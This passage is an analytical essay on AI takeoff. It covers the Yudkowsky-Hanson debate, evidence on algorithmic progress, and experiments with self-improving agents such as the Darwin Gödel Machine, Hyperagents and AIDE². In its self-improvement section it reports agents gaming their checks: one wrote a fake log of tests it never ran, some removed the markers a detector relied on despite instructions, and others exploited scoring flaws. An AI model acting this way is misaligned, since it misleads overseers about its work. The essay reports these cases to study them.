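Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken off, but gave different reasons. A word processor speeds up typing but not the hidden mental work of having good ideas. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. The team also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. Yudkowsky calculated that if a firm creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds it up by 0.5 percent. By the same calculation, if that firm did its own share 100 times as fast, its overall pace would only about double. A firm that created 90 percent of what it used would progress about 90 times as fast.

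In this reply, Yudkowsky concedes most of Hanson's point about firms but makes an exception for a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the intellectual labour the outside world does. Whether one project could build such a mind depends on how much of that labour consists of separate pieces of knowledge and how much a good general method can reproduce.

### Content and architecture

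Hanson called the small, modular features of a system its content, and the most important, least modular features its architecture. Image readers, search routines, and habits of attending to useful patterns would mostly count as content. He pictured a large community of AI developers who shared architectural standards and competed by accumulating content. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the others.

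He thought this would require a dense series of architectural insights, each strong enough to help the project find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Hanson considered even a millionfold gain nowhere near enough for a tiny project to overtake the world.

In 2010 Hanson made the argument again with cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how people have organised the city, and nobody understands that organisation in depth. A genius might in principle discover a theory of cities, use it to design a far better city and spend the profits on improving the theory. Hardly anyone expects this, because a city's success depends on a great many details being right. Hanson expected minds to improve in the same gradual way.

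Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, so a mind with a good enough architecture could acquire most of its content for itself. As evidence of how much architecture matters, he cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has specialised parts that pass information to one another, and a single skill such as biological research draws on many of them. He therefore doubted that anyone could build an AI that matched people at such research but could do nothing else, which would be like an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), an essay that scores the two men's forecasts, finds that he put the number of missing insights at about ten. He also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996, could run a mind roughly as smart as a human's.

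Hanson replied in 2011 that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture, which lets each generation inherit content. He added that supposedly new AI architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones.

### What each of them predicted

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his staff wrote down common sense by hand as logical statements. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson admired the project and reasoned that if Lenat was even roughly right, serious attempts at AI would import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky considered it hopeless. He suggested replacing every English name in an AI program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would keep little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that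 people would also lose the ability to converse if someone scrambled all their words. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

They also disagreed about whether projects would share modules. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would be in different languages, even if both ran the same source code. He argued that improvements to one system's code would also be hard to transfer to a system with a different design, so each project would keep its gains. Hanson answered that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of forms and then settle on a few, and that commercial developers, unlike visionaries, work hard to match standards.

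Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed about how large the decisive team would be. Yudkowsky thought "a brain in a box in a basement" might outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or hours, and MIRI, under an earlier name, had sought funding to build a self-improving AI itself. Hanson expected people who start from scratch to lose to established groups that pool their improvements.

### AlphaGo Zero

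In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. Yudkowsky saw this as a clear point in his favour, because in three days the program surpassed what people had learned over centuries, and it played better than earlier programs that had used human knowledge. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

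Both had a point. A single learning method had made a large stock of human-made parts unnecessary, as Yudkowsky said a good architecture would. But a computer can play unlimited practice games of Go and score each one exactly from the rules, so the program could generate its own content. DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II*, where players cannot see everything and have far more options, began by imitating human games. OpenAI's program for *Dota 2* learned from self-play, helped by rewards that people had designed, although *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* groups it with the *StarCraft II* program. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence about fields where a computer can supply the experience, but weak evidence about other fields.

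### Language models

Large language models partly match what each man expected. Training a model to predict the next piece of text enables it to translate, write programs and discuss medicine without a separate module for each. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's general architecture than to a collection of hand-built parts. But the models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, so they rely on inherited content more heavily than any earlier AI. They are also neural networks, an approach Yudkowsky had rejected for his own work because he distrusted attempts to build AI without understanding how intelligence works.

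Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined individual innovations to find where the gain came from. The researchers trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more computing each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

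Two innovations account for 88 percent of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that replaced an older type called the LSTM. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text.

This result supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to, because the size of the gain depended on computing power. In the small experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times, though this estimate is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Someone working on the Transformer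 in a basement, with little computing power, would have gained only a small part of that advantage.

The study deals mainly with architecture and leaves out most of the content. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience, without detailed measurements, that much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) with nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down into a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering for particular chips. If these guesses are about right, better data helped more than better algorithms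 did.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that Byrnes understates the contribution of algorithms by treating reinforcement learning and other training after the text-prediction stage as separate from efficiency. Such training lets a small model do what a much larger one could not do without it. This matters for the dispute because reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is a fairly compact idea that produced many recent gains in mathematics and programming.

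### The frontier in 2026

As of late 2026, the leading AI companies all use roughly the same method. They pre-train a large neural network on text and other data, then train it further with reinforcement learning. Their models are similar in ability, and each company needs huge data centres, a large staff and a lot of specially prepared data. No company has pulled far ahead of the others by using a secret architecture, and no small team has done so either.

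In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more from its computing power. He estimated that these improvements often multiply what a company gets by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and very occasionally by 10. Hanson had predicted roughly this distribution, with many small insights and a few large ones. If several companies make such discoveries at a similar rate, even a tenfold gain gives the company that finds it only a temporary lead.

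Followers can also catch up using less computing power. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* replies that the estimate depends on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, that used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the commenter argues, the result should be close to older estimates of about threefold a year.

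The Chinese company DeepSeek is an example of a follower that needed much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale, so they would have helped a much smaller team less.

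So far, Hanson has been right about how large the effort is and how close the competitors are. This counts against one project leaping ahead, but it doesn't show that progress must be slow. Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for a transition over several years to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times as fast as today's. And a single company may no longer be small relative to the economy in how much work it can do. Suppose a task needs 100,000 small insights. A team of ten engineers would have to find 10,000 each, but 50,000 copies of an AI agent would have to find only two each. The need for many parts would then be a weaker obstacle where agents can invent and test the parts on a computer, though still a serious one where the parts require customers, patients or factories.

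### Scoring the two forecasts

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* takes its predictions from the texts of the debate. For each one, it assesses whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been less surprised by the next fifteen years.

| Claim, with Yudkowsky in favour | Whom the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
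| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little, given the right architecture | Unclear |
| A few deep insights will be enough | Depends on the reading |

The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better, though it allows that the two could be judged about even or Hanson much better. It favors Hanson on the last claim if the claim is about how research proceeds, and Yudkowsky if it is about how simple the resulting system is. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that general architectures would work across many fields, because humans have no special part of the brain for designing cars, but the essay reports finding no such argument in the text. The toaster comparison comes close, but it is a prediction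 about a system's broad abilities and leaves open whether its design would be simple.

Readers disputed the verdicts on sharing more than any others. One replied that two language models can't exchange knowledge directly, and that developers usually train a new model from scratch. Averaging the internal values of two networks works mainly when both began from the same partly trained network. Others pointed out that developers can train one model on another's answers, or connect a vision network to a language model with little effort. The two sides were partly talking about different things. Research ideas and designs spread easily between companies, but what a network has learned is harder to extract and reuse. Modules written as ordinary code are even easier to share than ideas and designs, since a search routine or an image reader can often serve any model able to call it. That favours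 Hanson's view for module-creating systems, provided the company that owns a module lets others use it.

The conclusion about computing power also drew objections. One reader guessed that if researchers in 2008 had been given today's chips, they would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, but that with the recipe for a small language model instead, they might have had it working within a year. In favor of computing power, the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while image-recognition algorithms became about 44 times as efficient. The scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found suggests that neither factor deserves all the credit, because much of the best algorithm's value came from the growth in computing.

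Another commenter thought it was too early to settle most of the claims but was willing to judge two broader ones. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky was right that AI would come fairly soon and have very general architectures, and Hanson was right about computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This seems the fairest assessment, and it leaves open the possibility that a different architecture would need far fewer resources.

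### A different method that needs little further research

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the case for such an architecture. Byrnes believes that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. His evidence that the core exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. No one has worked out how the cortex produces these abilities.

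If someone did, Byrnes expects the resulting AI to learn to a human level from scratch with about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. One gaming graphics card might be enough. He also expects that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on progress in language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes's version of the step might take as little as part of a single training run or as long as two years.

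The gap is so short because a brain-like system would not get the early abilities that language models gain by imitating human text. It would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. Early versions would do nothing that language models could not already do better, so few people would notice them. By the time such a system could do impressive intellectual work, its makers would have solved nearly all the hard problems, and more copies, more speed and more training would take it past human level.

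This would be a sharp jump without self-improvement. Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think effort will rise sharply as AI takes over the research, whereas Byrnes expects difficulty to drop sharply once someone finds the right method. AI systems could then speed up the last stage, but most of the jump would already have happened. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument about modules would no longer be necessary.

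Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a big cluster to train a version that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would bring useful results earlier and smooth the transition. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick development. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took years to develop. Even for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that going from skilled human level to strongly superhuman took 30 to 300 times as much computing.

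Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps straight away. If the brain's method consists of 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers might find them one at a time. A third replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece goes in. Byrnes accepted that some intermediate parts could be useful, but maintained that they would not add up to anything impressive compared with language models.

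He also considered the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable method. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis had remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that it might still have an elegant proof. He doubted that AI would find the method before people did, because he expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming libraries. Even if AI did find it, he thought his forecast would change little, because the jump would come after the discovery, whoever made it.

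The history of language models gives him some support, though he says it is not very strong. If the Transformer contributed most of the gain in learning algorithms, researchers may usually come close to the limit of a method soon after they find it. But the Transformer's advantage also grew with computing power. If a brain-like method behaved the same way, companies with the largest data centres would get the most from it, so the jump would again be unlikely to start in a basement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms can support a plausible argument either for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on the other assumptions.

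Several findings would count against Byrnes. Language models might do something he thinks they never will, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Agents that finish a week's work in programming have already weakened his view of their limits, though running a company for years is a much harder test. A brain-like method might also prove useful on large clusters and then improve for several years as many teams added to it. Or neuroscientists might find that the cortex relies on dozens of distinct mechanisms, each of which makes an AI system slightly better when engineers copy it. The absence of a brain-like method is much weaker evidence against him, because he expects it to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it overtakes everything else, and he thinks it will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

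## What systems that build their own parts have achieved

Researchers have been writing programs that build some of their own parts since the late 1970s. People always fixed something in advance, such as the underlying model, the tests or the rule for choosing which version to work on next, so none of these programs is a full module-creating system. But several have completed many rounds of self-improvement. Premise 4 implies that each round should allow another at least as large or as quick, and premise 5 implies that a system with only part of the ability should achieve little.

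### Heuristics and skill libraries

In 1976 Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM that explored mathematics by following about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic took an operation on two numbers and used the same number for both, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM began with simple ideas about sets and got as far as prime numbers before it ran out of interesting ideas. Lenat thought this happened because heuristics about sets were poor guides to number theory, and AM could not write new ones.

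Its successor, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so one heuristic could edit another. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when it contributed to a valuable result. In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a war game called *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, testing designs in simulated battles. The fleet won the national tournament, and Lenat won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He had gone through the program's ideas every morning and thrown out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win.

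Eurisko then stopped finding useful heuristics. One new heuristic had reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that AM had done well because a small change to one of its short Lisp programs often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics, while a small change to a heuristic rarely produced another useful heuristic. Lenat concluded that his programs knew too little about the world and turned to Cyc. Eurisko stalled even though it could improve the rules by which it improved, as premise 3 requires.

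DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, built a library of functions. It searched for programs that solved a set of tasks, with a neural network guiding the search. It then stored code that several solutions shared as new functions and retrained the network to use the larger library. It made a function that finds the largest number in a list, used that to make one that finds the *n*th largest, and used that in turn to sort lists. Written with only the functions DreamCoder started with, the sorting program takes 32 function calls, and the researchers estimated that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

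Each new function made it possible to find longer programs, as premise 4 requires. But people chose the tasks, the search method and the rule for what to store, and progress ended when the tasks ran out. In one test, DreamCoder recovered 93 percent of 60 laws and formulas, mostly from physics, in eight cycles, which left few to find.

Voyager (2023) built its own library of programs for playing the video game *Minecraft*. GPT-4 chose a task, wrote a program to do it, read the error messages, judged whether the attempt had worked and stored successful programs for reuse. In 160 rounds Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents, and its library also helped in a newly generated world. Without the library, progress flattened in the later rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 writing the code, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*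 (2026) points out that agents of this kind do not rewrite the procedures that improve them. Voyager, for example, did not change how it added programs to its library.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues made that procedure editable in the Self-Taught Optimizer, also from 2023. They began with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one that scores highest. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods such as genetic algorithms, and some of the new versions also worked better on tasks not used in the process. The language model itself did not change. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

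### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied self-rewriting to a whole coding agent and judged changes by benchmark results instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold with two tools, one for running shell commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. The main benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent solves a task if its fix passes hidden tests.

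An archive holds the agents produced so far, beginning with the first one. Each round then has five steps.

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement. The edited copy is its child.
4. The child tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code it goes on to 50 more, and the best children try 200 in all.
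5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for picking parents favors agents that solve more tasks but gives them less weight as they produce more working children, so weak agents keep getting chances. An agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight 1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.05 with nine, which is about the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks.

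Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a second experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, and the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves a tool that could show selected lines and replace specific text. They had also learned to make several attempts at a bug, have a model pick the best one, and take earlier attempts into account when making new ones. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors performed worse than their own parents.

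Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

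When the starting agent did all the editing, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, though progress soon tapered off. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 and 10 points, so about two-fifths of the total gain depended on self-improvement. The rest came from trying many changes and testing them. Keeping an archive of earlier agents mattered more than which agent did the editing, because one bad change could ruin every later version when only the latest agent was kept.

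These comparisons are suggestive but imprecise. On 200 tasks, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the SWE-bench result comes from a single run. The full system also cost about twice as much to run as the versions without self-improvement or the archive. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably real.

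Some of the new modules were useful outside the setting that produced them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 percent of tasks in the best SWE-bench scaffold, compared with 19.0 percent in the original scaffold, and o3-mini's score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The Polyglot scaffold helped other models much less, adding only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, while the one evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

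The models, the archive, the rule for picking parents and the benchmarks stayed fixed. People also wrote o1's instructions on what sort of improvement to look for, and gave it the hidden tests for each failed task. The researchers checked the agents' code and found no memorised answers. The best agent did about as well as the leading open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but worse than the best commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

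Like Eurisko, the system sometimes earned credit it did not deserve. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The agent later read the log and took it as evidence that its changes had passed. The researchers then rewarded agents for not inventing tool results. Many found real solutions, but some removed the markers the detector relied on, although the instructions forbade it.

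Later systems changed the parts that this one held fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do instead of by their own scores, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself during a task.

### Reaching the underlying model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs, including some that help train the models it runs on, but it does not edit itself. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, and an evolutionary search keeps the promising versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide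 computing power.

AlphaEvolve made a piece of code that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The evaluator was close to ideal, since a computer can check the code's output and time the run. DeepMind described the gains from this feedback loop as moderate and said that each turn took months. If every turn saved another 1 percent, it would take 69 turns to halve the training time, or about 35 years at two turns a year. Faster training improves the next model only if the developer uses the time saved to train it further or run more experiments.

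Other researchers have let an agent change a model's parameters, or weights, as well as its scaffold. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved a system built around a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. One task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Rewriting the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 percent, mainly because the agent built and tuned a conventional text classifier. After progress stalled, the agent switched to training the model, and accuracy rose to 70.1 percent.

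The plateau at 50 percent was therefore the most that scaffold changes had achieved, not the limit of the whole system. The 70.1 percent score may overstate the system's ability, because the training reward came from running candidate programs on the same test cases used for the final score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that made the improvements, never changed.

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same combination more widely. Five leading models each had 24 hours, four graphics chips and $100 worth of help from a teacher model to improve an agent built on a small model, and could change both its weights and its scaffold. The tasks included repairing software, using a terminal and handling telecom customers' problems. The study compared the results with a version of the small model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, running in a well-designed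 scaffold. GPT-6 Astra closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the starting agent and that system, and Claude Opus 5 closed more than half.

The first version that the models submitted for scoring typically accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest single step in 25 of the 28 successful runs that passed an audit for cheating. Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models can make a strong first improvement but cannot yet use feedback from the improved system to make the next one. Gains also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra raised the score on the telecom tasks from 0.6 to 73.9 percent, but on the terminal tasks only from 2.5 to 24.4 percent, about half the yardstick system's score.

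*The Trinity* (2026) reports a similar curve for agents that work with images as well as text. The first of four rounds brought the largest gain, and the other three together added 9.4 points on the benchmarks used for training and 6.4 on unseen ones. One score, on a game called *Eleusis*, fell slightly between the first round and the last.

In these experiments the improver was usually a different and stronger model than the one it improved. *RSI-Env* (2026) instead let the updated system continue the research. The agent first rewrote its scaffold, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 82 to 85 percent. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to retrain its model, which reached 88 percent. Both steps added three points, though the second removed a slightly larger share of the remaining errors. Two steps are too few to show a trend. Elsewhere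 in the study, gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on others.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights directly. It works on tasks by day. At night it traces its failures to places in its neural network, changes the weights there and compares the result with the previous night's version on the same tasks. If the edit does not help, the agent undoes it. The experiment showed that such edits need not damage the model, but it lasted only four nights, which is too short to show what would happen if the process continued.

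Measured progress can also stall because of the test. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) notes that a plateau may mean that a model has reached its limit, or only that the chosen measure is no longer informative. Its training loop therefore changes what it measures when progress stops.

### Rewriting the improver

As *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues, a series of better agents does not show that the mechanism producing them has improved. Premise 4 depends on that mechanism.

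*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers as the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes the self-modification mechanism part of the program that the system edits. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rely on better coding to produce better self-modification, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. Improvement at another kind of task, such as reviewing papers, would not help it in the same way.

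The hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system on Polyglot. They also learned to predict whether conferences would accept papers, with 71 percent accuracy on new papers, and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. When the researchers kept using the original meta agent, the typical run stayed at zero on the paper task. The successful meta agents wrote their own performance tracker and a memory for plans and lessons from earlier rounds.

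The researchers tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements by moving it to a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The original meta agent made no progress in 50 rounds in the typical run. A meta agent taken from the earlier runs, paired with a new task agent, reached about 62 percent accuracy, while moving only the old task agent gave about 10 percent. The skill that transferred was therefore mainly skill at making improvements, which is good evidence for the first turn of the loop in premise 4.

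However, the advantage faded in longer runs. After rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, meta agents that started from the transferred version reached 64 percent and those that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that could be chance. Part of the transferred version's early lead came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the starting agent failed to do. The underlying model, the tasks and the evaluation method stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

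Gains from extra computing can be mistaken for gains from a better design. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents made several attempts at each task, which takes more computing than making one. *Dalek* cites a finding that, with equal feedback and computing budgets, automatically evolved scaffolds do not consistently beat giving a model more attempts. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave every version of their agent the same budget for each task to address this problem.

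AIDE² improves an agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs of AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent divides its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and it reads short summaries of its earlier work instead of the whole record. On some benchmarks, the summaries made its typical prompt about 50 times shorter.

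The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the process. One involved speeding up progress on a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem new to the system. The final agent also exploited flaws in the scoring less often, on 32 percent of a separate set of tasks, compared with 55 percent for the starting agent. But the agent from step 47 did better than the one from step 85 on two of the four benchmarks, so some of the later gains did not carry over.

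The engineers' agent had written all the rewrites in that run. To find out whether the improved agent was also better at making improvements, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. The agent from step 47 did the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps, and the engineers' agent did it in three more, all from the same starting code. The new agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the others at 0.782. The new agent seemed to reach that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and more runs would have cost too much. Both averages are close to the original run's final grade of 0.778, which suggests that the process was nearing a limit whichever agent did the rewriting.

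*Rehearse* (2026) describes one way success can slow self-improvement. As an automated research system accumulates successful experiments, its judgement about what to try next becomes more definite but less reliable.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) may be the closest match to the route planner that builds its own image reader. In its system, an agent that lacks a tool can ask for it. A second agent writes the tool and its tests, and a fixed program runs those tests before the first agent can use the tool. Another agent proposes changes to the rest of the system, including its own instructions. The fixed program rejects changes that reduce scores noticeably or raise costs too much. If a change brings an unusually large gain, as a sudden jump would, the program pauses until a person reviews it.

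### Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, gives mathematics a nearly perfect evaluator. Once Lean accepts a theorem, any later proof can use it without testing it again, which makes the theorem an unusually reliable module. In August 2026 a team of AI agents used Lean to build one of the largest structures that agents have yet made from their own parts.

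Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected that translating it into a form a computer could check would take years, but Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, more than five times as many as the main community library of proofs contains, and the final proof depends on about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

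The work sped up as it went on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives totals of about 2,100 theorems on the second day, more than 10,000 on the sixth and 29,511 at the end. That is roughly 1,000 a day at first, then 2,000, then nearly 4,000. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of one major component, and they finished it that evening. A growing stock of proved results may have helped, but so may easier statements or more agents. A count of theorems also doesn't measure how hard each one was.

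A perfect evaluator also makes it easier to use many copies of the same model, which tend to fail at the same things. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 55 software bugs to 30 agents from one model family. There was at least one bug on which all 30 agents failed, and 23 on which most of them failed, so a majority vote would have gone wrong on those 23. Lean can check each proof, so one agent's correct proof is enough and no vote is needed.

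Even so, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the statement is worth proving or means what its author intended. Other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after people moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab research group had helped build. The platform maps which theorems depend on which, so that agents can see what to prove next, and lets them search for results to reuse. The agents produced tens of thousands of modules, but people supplied the platform, which was the module the agents had been missing.

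The model did not change during the run, and the agents followed a known proof. People gave them the final statement and occasional advice about priorities, but no mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The run is strong evidence that agents can build on their own work at great length, but weak evidence that doing so makes them better at building.

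### What the curves show about a threshold

None of the self-rewriting systems clearly accelerated from round to round. Most gained a lot early and less later, and the early gains often came from fixing basic problems, such as an answer in the wrong format or a tool that could only overwrite whole files. Someone who rejects premise 4 would expect this pattern. The results also count against premise 5, because each system had only part of the ability to create modules and still achieved something useful.

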